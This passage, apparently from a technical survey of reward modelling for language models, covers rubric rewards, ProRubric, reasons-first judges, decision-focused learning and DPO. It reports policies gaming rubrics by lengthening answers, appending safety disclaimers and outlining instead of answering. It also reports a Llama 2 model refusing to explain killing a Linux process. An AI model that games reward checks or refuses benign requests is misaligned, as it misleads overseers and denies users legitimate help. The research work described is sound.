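| Something to include | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Something to avoid or get right | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

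This imbalance is easy to create because an author can list the facts that a good answer contains, but not every way in which an answer could mislead. Zhang and colleagues' refinements suggest the same difficulty. GPT-4.1 added penalties and prohibitions more often after comparing good responses than after comparing great ones, which make few of the mistakes that would call for a penalty.

During training, the policy's average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which are easy to append to any answer. Answers met the criteria for these disclaimers 26% of the time before training and 60% after. Answers that met more of the criteria for inclusion also made more false claims, mainly because they made more claims altogether, and their error rate was no higher.

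These patterns are correlations, and the researchers ran each configuration only once. They did not test whether adding more penalties would have prevented the decline. The judges without rubrics also had criteria. They had instructions to count false claims and to rank a short, accurate response above a long one with several errors, which favours the original policy's style. The experiment shows that two reasonable standards can produce sharply different judgments of the same policy. It would take human readers to establish which standard is closer to what patients want.

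Training with a checklist can also produce responses that don't answer the request. In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, some policies learned to write a high-level overview of the requested response instead of the response itself.

### Cheap criteria and critical ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum. Suppose a parent asks about a baby with a fever, and the rubric gives a weight of 3 to recommending urgent care and a weight of 1 to each of six smaller points. Two of the smaller points, the baby's age and the warning signs, concern the decision to seek care, and the other four concern care at home. An answer that covers all six smaller points but never recommends urgent care scores 6/9 = 0.67. A better answer, which recommends urgent care and covers the age and the warning signs,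 scores only 5/9 = 0.56.

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, divides the criteria into two to five groups and awards a group's weight only if the response meets every criterion in it. In the example, urgent care, age and warning signs form one group with a weight of 5, and the home care points form another with a weight of 4. The first answer now scores 4/9 = 0.44 and the second still scores 0.56. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the response makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care.

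Grouping criteria changes how much reward the policy gains by learning to meet one more of them. In a group of four equally weighted criteria, the gain depends on how often the policy meets the other three. If it meets each of those independently half the time, learning to meet the fourth adds half as much reward as it would under a weighted sum. At 90%, it adds almost three times as much as under a weighted sum.

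The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical prompts with several versions of the reward, and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge the answers on two measures. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each case, which is the measure usually published. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

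| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria given more weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training with the weighted sum cut appropriateness by more than half while coverage rose. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing duplicates didn't help, nor did shorter answers. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss. But asking the judge for one overall score worked as well as ProRubric, so the grouping may not be essential. The loss seems to come from scoring each criterion separately. In science, however, where the criteria require derivations, one overall score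 recovered much less of the loss than ProRubric did.

The incentive was visible before any training. Editing the untrained policy's answers to name a relevant item without explaining it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. With ProRubric, the first edit raised the score by 2.2 points and the second lowered it by 2.2.

Training with ProRubric still left appropriateness 17 points below the untrained policy. ProRubric adds up scores across groups of criteria, so a policy can make up for failing one group by doing well on others. The trained policy's answers were also about three times as long as the untrained policy's. Some of the remaining loss may come from missing penalties, the explanation Mahmoud and colleagues favour. However, removing most of the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points, which suggests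 that in medicine the way criteria were combined mattered more than these particular penalties.

The decline isn't universal. In writing, training with the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points. In medicine, a policy fine-tuned on the response with the highest rubric score from each set of six samples reached 66.3, well above the untrained policy. The quality of those responses may explain part of the gain, but the result fits the earlier pattern that selecting among a few samples does less damage than policy gradient training. Ahmadi and colleagues also report a more encouraging result for heart questions, where a clinician rated 61% of their trained policy's responses clinically acceptable and fewer than 2% unsafe.

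### Judges that write their reasons first

Without a rubric, a judge can still make its standards visible by writing out its reasons before choosing between two responses, in effect inventing criteria for each comparison. This is slower than producing a single score, but it lets developers inspect the reasons. Those reasons matter because equally accurate judges can train very different policies, as Lai and colleagues found.

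Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared the reasons given by language-model judges with those of human experts. They used GPT-5 to split the experts' written explanations into separate points, then measured the share of these points that each judge recovered in its five most important reasons. The best of the 19 models recovered only about 40%. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini recovered almost 50% fewer human reasons.

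In one case, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. Both o3 and o3-mini correctly chose the second response. The explanation from o3 pointed out that the first response exceeded the limit and left out the game's name. The explanation from o3-mini cited the second response's emoji and a heading that claimed the advertisements were under 100 characters, but o3-mini did not check their length. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write the heading and ignore the limit.

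Training a judge only to choose correctly made its reasons worse. A Qwen judge went from recovering 25% of the points humans made to 21%, and the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues then multiplied the reward for a correct choice by a score for matching the human reasons, so a correct choice with no matching reason earned nothing. With this reward, the judge recovered 37% of the human points. Its accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of difficult judgments, was 82.0%, compared with 75.7% for the judge trained on choices alone.

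Training with the better judge also produced a better policy. It scored 69.1% instead of 62.0% on creative writing and 21.2% instead of 19.1% on hard prompts, though the hard-prompt difference is within the margin of error. This is direct evidence that learning why people choose can help more than learning only what they choose, but it comes from one starting policy.

Wang and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for correct choices with bad reasons, but nothing in the experiment suggests an intention to deceive. A low score for the judge's reasons may also mean that it found valid ones the expert didn't write down. The written reasons also may not have produced the verdict. When the researchers rewarded the judge only for its reasons, it began to make choices that contradicted them.

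### Who chooses the criteria and the weights?

Rubrics are most useful when people can agree on what an answer must contain but a learned score would also reward something else. They let a developer state that a diagnosis matters and a confident tone doesn't, without finding thousands of comparisons that separate the two. But developers still need a way to choose the criteria. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 chose them without input from users, following instructions to give a weight of 3 to anything whose absence would frustrate the user.

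Having experts write the criteria brings in more human judgment, but it doesn't remove disagreement. HealthBench's criteria come from 262 physicians. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that when physicians applied the benchmark's consensus criteria to the same responses, their agreement averaged 0.65, where 1 is perfect. On the same measure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.71. A better judge can therefore match physicians' verdicts more closely, but it can't agree with all of them when they disagree with one another.

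Suppose the college chatbot's rubric gives a weight of 1 to leaving out information that most users don't need and a weight of w to mentioning the Pell Grant. The answer with the grant scores higher only if w is more than 1. A developer could estimate w from people's comparisons by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the judge's verdicts on each criterion. But 60% of users prefer the answer without the grant, so the fitted weight would be below 1 and the policy would again leave the grant out. To protect the students who need the money, someone has to set w above 1 despite the comparisons. A rubric makes that choice easy to see and change, but the developer still needs a reason for it beyond the ratings.

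## Can a reward model be trained for decisions directly?

A reward model can be trained for decisions directly, but only approximately. Such training penalises each error by how much true reward the policy loses because of it, which nobody can compute without knowing the true reward. Researchers who plan delivery routes or control simulated machines often know the equivalent of the true reward, and some have successfully trained models this way. A developer who has only ratings can come closest by training the model to predict ratings of the responses the policy is likely to give.

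### Choosing routes instead of predicting travel times

The clearest version of the idea comes from operations research, which uses mathematics to plan things like deliveries and stock levels. The usual method, predict-then-optimise, has two steps. A model learns to predict unknown quantities, such as the travel time on each road, with as little error as possible. A solver then finds the best route for those predictions. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, train the model on the cost of the resulting decision instead. If c is the list of true costs, ĉ the predicted costs, and w*(ĉ) the decision that looks best given the predictions, their loss is

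$$c^\top w^*(\hat c) - c^\top w^*(c)$$

This loss is the true cost of the chosen route minus the true cost of the best one, so it is a form of regret. Training on such a loss is called decision-focused learning.

Suppose the motorway takes 30 minutes and the back road takes 32. If a model predicts 31 and 30.5, it is off by at most 1.5 minutes, but the driver takes the back road and the loss is 2. A model that predicts 10 and 50 is off by 20 and 18 minutes, but its loss is 0 because the driver still takes the motorway.

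In the simplest case, a policy chooses between two responses and every mistake carries the same penalty. The decision loss then reduces to the share of wrong choices, so ranking accuracy already measures it for such a policy.

The loss is hard to train on. Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson (2025) explain in *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* that a small change in the predictions usually leaves the decision unchanged and occasionally flips it, so the gradient is zero or undefined. Ties are also a problem, because a model that predicts zero cost for every road makes all routes look equally good. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) describes a version of the loss that rules out such trivial solutions.

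Elmachtoub and Grigas train on a smoother substitute for the decision loss. They prove that, with unlimited data, minimising this substitute also minimises the decision loss if the costs have a continuous distribution that is symmetric about its mean. In their shortest-path experiments, the advantage of this method over ordinary training generally grew as the model became less able to represent the true costs. A linear model trained for decisions beat a random forest, a much more flexible method, when the true relationship was highly nonlinear.

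Training this way takes more computing time because the solver has to run repeatedly. Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues run the solver only occasionally and reuse information from its last solution between runs. On two kinds of problem, their method produced decisions at least as good as those of the leading alternatives, with much less training time.

### Accurate models that control badly

Reinforcement learning has the same problem when an agent plans with a learned dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) trained 1,000 such models for cartpole, a simulated task in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright. Models that predicted data from expert runs more accurately tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend for accuracy on data covering the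 whole range of states.

They then tried to break the link between prediction accuracy and reward. Starting from a model that earned a reward of 176, they adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the reward as low as possible without making its predictions fit the data any worse. The reward fell to 98, while the predictions became slightly better. The two models produced similar planned movements except at one moment, when a small change in the prediction led to a very different outcome. The result shows that a test of average prediction accuracy can miss a fault that cuts the reward almost in half. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a fault, because they searched for this model deliberately.

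Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much a model can get wrong without affecting the agent's plans. Many planning methods repeatedly update an estimate v of how valuable each state is:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

The expectation is over the actions that policy π takes and the states s′ that follow. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same update for every pairing of a policy and a value function from those sets. For example, a driving agent's model could be wrong about the clouds if no value function in the set depends on them. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) stresses that a model can ignore whatever is unrelated to the task.

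The more policies and value functions a model has to be right for, the less it can differ from the true model. With ten states and four actions, the transition probabilities contain 360 free numbers. If the model has to be right for four independent policies and five independent value functions, at most 200 remain free. With ten independent value functions, only the true model qualifies. Grimm and colleagues also prove that ordinary training can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when one is available. A model too small to represent everything may use its capacity to predict details that don't affect decisions, such as the clouds.

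### From dynamics models to reward models

Lambert and Calandra apply this argument to language models, with the reward model in place of the dynamics model. They identify three links that developers take for granted, one between each pair of the reward model, the policy and the final evaluation. In one of their examples, a Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to "kill a Linux process", apparently because it treated ending a computer program as killing a living creature. They suspect that searching for training runs in which the reward rises steadily makes such mismatches more likely, since the reward can rise without the model improving.

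Their position paper reports no experiment like the one with cartpole. They point out that the problem is harder for language models, because "a good answer" is less clearly defined than the reward in a control task, and the people who supply the comparisons are not the people who will use the model.

### What a decision loss would require

For a policy trained with a KL penalty, the decision loss has a simple form. The earlier formula for the training objective implies that a policy trained on learned scores r̂ falls short of the best achievable value by

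$$\beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_{\hat r} \,\|\, \pi_r)$$

where π_r is the policy that training on the true reward would produce. In the four-response example, with β = 0.1, this loss is 0.088 when the scores of A and B are swapped and 0.00009 when those of C and D are. The decision loss therefore differs by a factor of about a thousand between two swaps with the same predictive fit. The KL penalty also removes the difficulty with gradients, because the policy changes smoothly with the scores instead of jumping from one response to another.

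The remaining problem is that π_r depends on the true reward. Elmachtoub and Grigas assume that the training data contains the true cost of every road, including roads nobody took, but comparisons show only which of two responses a person preferred. A developer could estimate the missing rewards with a second reward model, but if that model were good enough to define the decision loss, training the policy on it directly would usually be simpler.

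An exception is when the better model is too slow or too opaque to use. Amad and van der Schaar (2026), in *DT2*, study digital twins, which are simulated copies of real systems such as patients. They first estimate the value of several candidate policies from recorded data. These estimates can rank treatments, but they don't show a doctor what would happen to the patient. The researchers therefore train the twin both to predict what happens next and to rank the policies as the estimates do. For each pair of policies, the ranking part of the loss rewards

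$$\tanh(\Delta/\alpha)\,\tanh(\hat\Delta/\alpha)$$

where Δ is the estimated difference in value, Δ̂ is the difference according to the twin, and α sets how sharply the function rises. If two policies are about equally good, Δ is close to zero and the pair hardly counts.

On a set of control tasks, this cut regret by more than half while raising squared prediction error by only 17%. The advantage also held for policies not used in training. By analogy, a developer could use a slow but careful judge to train a fast reward model, giving extra weight to pairs where a mistake would do more harm. The fast model would inherit the judge's errors, just as the twin inherits errors in the estimated values.

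### Prediction on the right pairs

Without such a judge, the formula still shows which errors matter. Let e(y) be the error in the score of response y. If the errors are small compared with β, the decision loss is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2\beta} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \pi_r(y)\,\pi_r(y')\,\left(e(y) - e(y')\right)^2$$

An error in the gap between two responses therefore counts in proportion to how often the best policy would produce both of them.

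Log loss also roughly measures squared error in the reward gap, but it weights pairs differently. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, a small error e(y) − e(y′) in the gap adds about ½ p(1 − p)(e(y) − e(y′))² to the loss on a pair, where p is the true chance that people prefer y. For gaps of up to 1, p(1 − p) only ranges from 0.25 down to 0.20, so ordinary log loss, measured on pairs of responses from the best policy, comes close to a decision loss. Much of the conflict between predicting ratings and making good decisions is therefore about which ratings to predict.

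In the example, two responses drawn from the starting policy are A and B 8% of the time and C and D 12% of the time. When they are drawn from the best policy at β = 0.1, they are A and B 46% of the time and C and D about once in 13 million pairs. The developer doesn't know the best policy during training, but can approximate the pairs it would produce by collecting new labels or reweighting old ones.

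**Collecting new labels** means sampling responses from the current policy, asking raters to compare them, updating the reward model, then continuing to train the policy. Oprea and Bâra describe this as a shift from training the reward model once to retraining it throughout. Lu and colleagues' results on policies' own answers suggest this should help, but Wen and colleagues' results leave the size of the benefit uncertain.

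Raters can't correct a mistake about a response that the policy has stopped giving, so the timing of new labels matters. Suppose the reward model has swapped A and B. At β = 0.1, the trained policy still produces A often enough that 6% of pairs compare the two. At β = 0.02, only about one pair in 44,000 does, so new labels would almost never reveal that A is better. Labeling also takes raters' time. Some developers replace raters with language models that judge responses, which brings back the problem of errors that the labels share with the judge.

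**Reweighting old labels** needs no new raters. A developer gives more weight to existing comparisons in which the current policy is likely to produce both responses. If 10,000 comparisons used pairs drawn from the starting policy, about 800 would be between A and B, and those would get nearly all the weight. With real language models, the weights would be far more uneven, because the probability of a long response is a product of hundreds of token probabilities. A few comparisons could therefore dominate the training.

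Lambert and colleagues tested a similar scheme on cartpole, weighting each data point by its closeness to an expert's path. It helped when data was scarce but made results more variable when data was plentiful. Models trained only on points very near the expert's path did worse, because they were unreliable when the agent strayed from it. The method also requires knowing the best path in advance, but in most tasks the goal is to find that path.

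The same danger applies to reward models. The best policy would almost never invent a source, so weights based on that policy would give almost no weight to comparisons that involve invented sources. But in the earlier example, the reward model overrated such responses and they came to dominate the policy's output. The approximation above fails for errors that large. The comparisons therefore have to cover responses that a mistaken reward model might make common, as well as those a good policy would produce.

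### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A developer who can choose the questions might ask raters only about pairs that could change the policy's choice. But close choices take the most labels to settle. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, 55% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer A to D. For a 95% chance that most raters pick A, the developer needs about 270 comparisons of A with B but only about 11 of A with D.

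The loss from a wrong choice also differs between pairs. Choosing B instead of A loses 0.2 and choosing D instead of A loses 1, so the first labels should compare A and D unless the answer is already clear. If the gap between two responses were only 0.02, finding out which is better would take about 27,000 comparisons and prevent a loss of only 0.02. A sensible rule is to ask about the pair for which one more label would most reduce the expected loss, and to stop when no pair is worth paying to label. In practice, a reward model also has to generalise across prompts, so a developer would apply the rule to kinds of response rather than single pairs.

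To estimate that expected loss, the developer needs to know where the reward model is unsure. An ensemble of reward models can help, with raters judging the pairs on which the models pick different winners. But when all the models make the same mistake, as they did about lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, they pick the same winner and raters aren't asked to judge the pair. The selected pairs also make a poor test set because they over-represent difficult cases, so some of the labeling budget has to go to pairs chosen at random.

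### Adjusting the reward through the policy

A more ambitious approach puts the whole process inside the training of the reward model. In two-level training, the inner level finds the best policy for the current reward, and the outer level changes the reward according to how that policy behaves. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, write RLHF in this form:

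$$\min_x\; \mathbb{E}_{d_1, d_2 \sim \pi^*(x)}\left[\text{log loss}(d_1, d_2; x)\right]$$

Here x stands for the reward model's parameters, π*(x) is the best policy for that reward, and d₁ and d₂ are two samples of that policy's behaviour that a person compares. The outer loss is still log loss, but the pairs now come from the policy that the reward produces, and the gradient accounts for how changing the reward would change the pairs.

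That second part can mislead because a reward model can lower its loss a little by steering the policy towards responses that are easy to compare, whether or not they are better. Even with perfect predictions, the average log loss is 0.69 for comparisons of A with B and 0.58 for A with D, because people agree more about A and D.

Two-level training also takes a lot of computation, since in principle each change to the reward requires training a new policy. Yang and colleagues found a way to compute the gradient without the second derivatives that some earlier methods needed. Their proofs cover problems with finitely many states and actions, and they tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots. Neither the proofs nor the tests show that the method would work for a large language model with human raters.

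*From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the same structure when there are good examples but no comparisons. The outer level chooses the reward so that the resulting model assigns high probability to the examples. In a simplified case with normally distributed data, the best reward penalises deviations less in directions where the data is noisier. The reward therefore learns which differences matter, but the researchers tested the method on tabular classification and dynamics models, not on human preferences.

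Joint training can also produce a model that is inaccurate by design. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) train a dynamics model and a policy on one shared objective, a lower bound on the logarithm of the true expected return. The best model for this objective exaggerates the chance of good outcomes in proportion to their reward. If an action gives a reward of 1 or 9 with equal probability, the model predicts 9 with a probability of 90%. A correction in the policy's reward prevents this optimism from inflating the objective, and the optimism can help the agent explore. But if the same model were used to forecast rewards, its forecasts would be far too high.

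### Dropping the separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the handover from reward model to policy. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that it trains the policy on comparisons in much the same way as supervised learning. The derivation begins with the formula for the best KL-penalised policy and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

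The last term cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference between two scores. The loss for a comparison becomes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting policy. No reward model has to score new samples, which makes the procedure simpler and cheaper.

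DPO still trains for prediction, even though its output is a policy. It uses the same log loss as before, which measures how well the policy's implied scores predict people's choices and weights pairs by how often they occur in the dataset. If the implied scores swap A and B, the policy mostly gives B, as it would with a separate reward model. Lambert and Calandra accept that DPO reduces the mismatch between reward model and policy, but they warn that joining the two creates new problems.

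DPO's main practical drawback is that its comparisons are usually fixed before training starts. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, instead uses reinforcement learning with a reward model so that the reward applies to the policy's own responses. Results don't clearly favour either method, since DPO did about as well as the better PPO runs in the RewardBench 2 experiments. DPO also ties the result to one policy and one β, so changing either usually means training again.

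### Many models fit one decision

A reward model trained for one decision may be useless for another. If a model scores response A above the others, best-of-N chooses A whenever it is available, however the model ranks B, C and D. A decision loss measured only on sets that include A is therefore the same for all such models, even though they can make very different choices when A is missing.

Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, show that a model trained for decisions under one reward can perform poorly when the reward changes. Their agent learns a dynamics model, and the reward is known but may change later, for example when a patient cares more about side effects than the patients in the training data did. In a small test, the agent moved 1.5 units per step in one direction and 5 in the other, but its model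 could use only a single number for both. The training reward depended only on the first direction, so decision-focused training settled near 1.5. When the reward also came to depend on the second direction, with a heavy penalty for going too far, an agent that expected to move 1.5 units would move 5 and overshoot. Ordinary training settled on the average, 3.25, which was wrong for both directions but worked better after the reward changed.

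Their remedy, robust decision-focused learning, trains a model to do well on average across the rewards it may face later, while still earning a minimum return on the training reward. They tested it on a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, using linear models too simple to represent how tumours grow. The table gives the root mean squared error of each model's predictions.

| Quantity predicted | Trained to predict | Trained for one reward | Robust method |
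|---|---|---|---|
| Drug concentration | 0.142 | 3.936 | 1.699 |
| Growing tumour tissue | 0.873 | 3.476 | 2.358 |
| Dormant tumour tissue | 6.804 | 7.527 | 7.412 |
| Damaged tumour tissue | 5.193 | 5.917 | 5.298 |

The model trained to predict was the most accurate on every row but led to poor treatment plans. For patients who could tolerate only four to six doses, plans from the robust model shrank the tumour's average diameter by about 35%, compared with 20% for the model trained for one reward. For patients who could tolerate more, plans from both models shrank it by about 50%. The robust model lost a lot of accuracy in predicting drug concentration, though less than half as much as the model trained for one reward, and it led to better decisions when the patients' priorities changed.

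The robust model made useful errors for patients who wanted to avoid side effects. It overestimated the drug's concentration late in treatment and when the level was already high, so it held back doses. The model trained for one reward had the opposite bias and dosed too aggressively. Several models trained for that one reward did about equally well on it but very differently on others, so testing only on the training reward would have given a developer no reason to prefer one over another.

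These gains required an accurate simulator and a known range of future rewards. A developer of reward models has neither, since the equivalent of the simulator would be the true reward, which is missing. A reward model trained for one use can still transfer poorly to another. For example, the reward model that underrated B suited KL-penalised training but not best-of-4 sampling.

Malik and colleagues found that general reward models also transfer imperfectly when lineage or prompts don't match. By contrast, Amad and van der Schaar's twins kept their advantage on new policies, although the reward stayed the same. Training for decisions therefore makes transfer riskier, but it isn't the only cause of failure.

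### When a general model is the better purchase

A general predictive model is the better choice when many policies will use it. Grimm and colleagues' result explains why, because each added use leaves fewer models whose errors are harmless. *Rufus-Air* is a current example. It used an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series to score responses to 75,815 prompts, without collecting new human labels. It corrected for length with a separate penalty, which allowed it to adapt the reward to its policy without retraining the reward model.

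Suppose a general set of comparisons needs 40,000 labels and a set targeted at one policy needs 10,000. For five or more policies, the general set needs fewer labels in total, as long as the reward model trained on it works for all of them. It is also the safer choice for a developer who hasn't yet chosen a policy, a value of β, or between best-of-N and training.

The case for prediction also tends to get stronger as models and datasets grow, since Elmachtoub and Grigas found that decision-focused training helps most when the model can't represent the truth. But Amad and van der Schaar still found an advantage for decision-focused training with highly flexible models, perhaps because training on limited data never reaches the perfect model even when one is available.

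Targeted labels make more sense for a developer with one important policy, familiar prompts and raters who can label more pairs during training. Even that developer can reasonably start with a general model, because they can't identify the pairs that matter until a policy starts producing them.
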